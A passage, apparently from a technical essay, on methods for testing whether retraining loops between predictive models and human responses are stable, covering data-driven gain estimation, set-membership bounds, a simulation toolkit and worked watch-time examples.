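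The Wisconsin loop was also too slow for Hardt's method. A student scored in the 2013–14 school year would graduate in 2018 and could first influence the 2018–19 model. Students scored by that model would graduate in 2023, the year the system ended. Schools could have changed how they responded to the scores in the meantime without anyone measuring it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help the schools gave.

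### Estimating gain and dissipativity from data

Control engineers have methods for checking a block's gain or dissipativity from recordings of its inputs and outputs, without modeling the block. Sivaranjani and colleagues survey these methods, whose guarantees depend on different assumptions.

One approach uses a 2005 result by Willems and colleagues, known as the fundamental lemma. If a block is linear and the recording is noise-free and varied enough, every shorter recording the block could produce is a combination of pieces of the original. A computer can then check an energy inequality for all of them at once. The recording must last at least

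(inputs + 1) × (internal states + horizon) − 1

rounds, where the horizon is the number of rounds the guarantee covers. With one input, two internal states and a horizon of 20 rounds, this is 43 rounds. With ten inputs, it is 241, or almost seven years at 36 deployments a year.

Set-membership methods allow noise but require a known limit on its size. They find every system of a given type that could have produced the data, then check that all of them have the required property. For the watch-time loop, suppose predictions of 20 and 40 seconds lead to average watch times of 26 and 42 seconds, and each average is within one second of the true value. The true difference is then between 14 and 18 seconds, so k lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and the loop passes the small-gain test. If the two predictions were only 2 seconds apart and the watch times 1.6 seconds apart, k could be anywhere from −0.2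 to 1.8. Ordinary retraining in a settled loop changes predictions and watch times by similarly small amounts, so an operator would have to make larger changes on purpose. The result depends on the response being linear and the noise limit being correct.

Other methods run a series of experiments, each chosen to help find the input that the block amplifies most. Sivaranjani and colleagues warn that these methods can need many experiments, give guarantees only over a finite horizon, and may suggest inputs that violate safety conditions. On a platform, this would mean searching for the model that changes people's behaviour the most.

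Ye and Tang (2025), in *Technical Report for Dissipativity Learning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space*, extend the idea to nonlinear systems. Their method learns a storage function and a supply rate from data and gives bounds on the gain that hold with a chosen probability. It assumes that the operator can measure the system's internal state, that the dynamics have no jumps, and that the recordings are independent and use random inputs. But a platform usually has only one user population with one history, and it can't observe viewers' habits directly. The method also needs a lot of data. One term in the error bound shrinks with the sixth root of the number of samples, so halving that term takes 64 times as many samples.

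### A toolkit for testing loops

*humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software for testing loops between AI systems and people who respond at random. The user describes in code the AI system, the filter that prepares its data, and the probabilities of people's possible responses. The software then simulates the loop and estimates a contraction factor, the average ratio by which one round changes the distance between two states. If this factor stays below a fixed number less than 1 for every pair of states, the loop is ergodic.

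A simulation can test only some pairs of states, so it may miss the worst pair. The framework also assumes that people do not communicate with one another, except in response to information the AI system broadcasts. Nazarov and colleagues name scale as the main limitation. Methods with a known error can handle neural networks with depths and widths in the hundreds, while methods that work at any size have no error bound known in advance.

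The software can show an operator what follows from an assumed response, but it does not measure the response. In one example, two populations of 20 agents follow response curves that the researchers specified. To use the software for a real platform, someone would have to replace these curves with experimental estimates and allow for errors in those estimates.

### Worst cases between tested models

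The main objection to certifying a real loop is that a finite number of deployments cannot reveal the worst-case gain. For example, a platform could not determine it by testing four predictions for a video.

| Deployed prediction (seconds) | Average watch time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25 |
| 30 | 32 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 47.5 |

Between neighbouring tests, watch time rises by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75 seconds for each extra second predicted. These rates look safe, but the tests could have missed a jump at 44 seconds, where the video might move onto the front page. The platform can rule out such a jump only by assuming that the response is smooth.

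With such an assumption, the same four tests can give a local certificate. If the slope of the response changes by at most 0.01 per second of prediction, the slope anywhere in a 10-second interval is at most 0.05 above the interval's average. The incremental gain is then at most 0.85 between 20 and 50 seconds. A full refit from any prediction in this range gives a new prediction between 25 and 47.5 seconds, so the loop stays where the bound applies, even if outside disturbances shift the prediction by up to 2.5 seconds per round.

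This works for one prediction, but testing four settings for each of ten parameters would require about a million combinations. An operator could instead test randomly chosen changes to the model. If 60 independent changes all show a ratio below 0.9, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such changes would have a ratio above 0.9. But the changes that retraining produces are not random, and it might repeatedly produce one of the exceptions.

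People also change, and Sivaranjani and colleagues note that it is difficult to collect enough data to identify a system that can vary arbitrarily over time. A certificate could have an expiry date if the operator assumes a limit on how fast k can rise. For example, if k is at most 0.8 today and rises by no more than 0.02 a month, it cannot reach 1 for ten months. Nobody could verify that limit in advance, so the operator would have to keep repeating the experiment.

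Another option is to make the learner less sensitive, so that a rough estimate of the population's gain is enough. With a ridge penalty of δ = 2, the watch-time loop is stable for any k between −3 and 3. An operator whose experiments suggest a value near 1.2 would then have a wide margin for error, but the penalty would introduce the bias described earlier. No finite penalty can compensate for a jump in the population's response, because the gain is unbounded there. Farina and Perdomo's random mixtures of models don't require a smooth response, but they guarantee stability only on average.

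The ratio of successive changes can still serve as an alarm. If it repeatedly exceeds 1, the operator has reason to pause retraining and run a randomised experiment. Drift can cause false alarms, and a ratio below 1 does not prove that the loop is stable, as the table of Hardt's ratios showed. Training a separate model on each half of the user base and comparing the two would make the alarm more reliable, because drift shared by both halves cancels out.

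None of these studies describes an operator that has published a stability certificate for a deployed retraining loop. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues needed a browser extension because they could not control the search engines' algorithms. The companies that run such systems could randomise exposure on their own servers for far more than 85 people.
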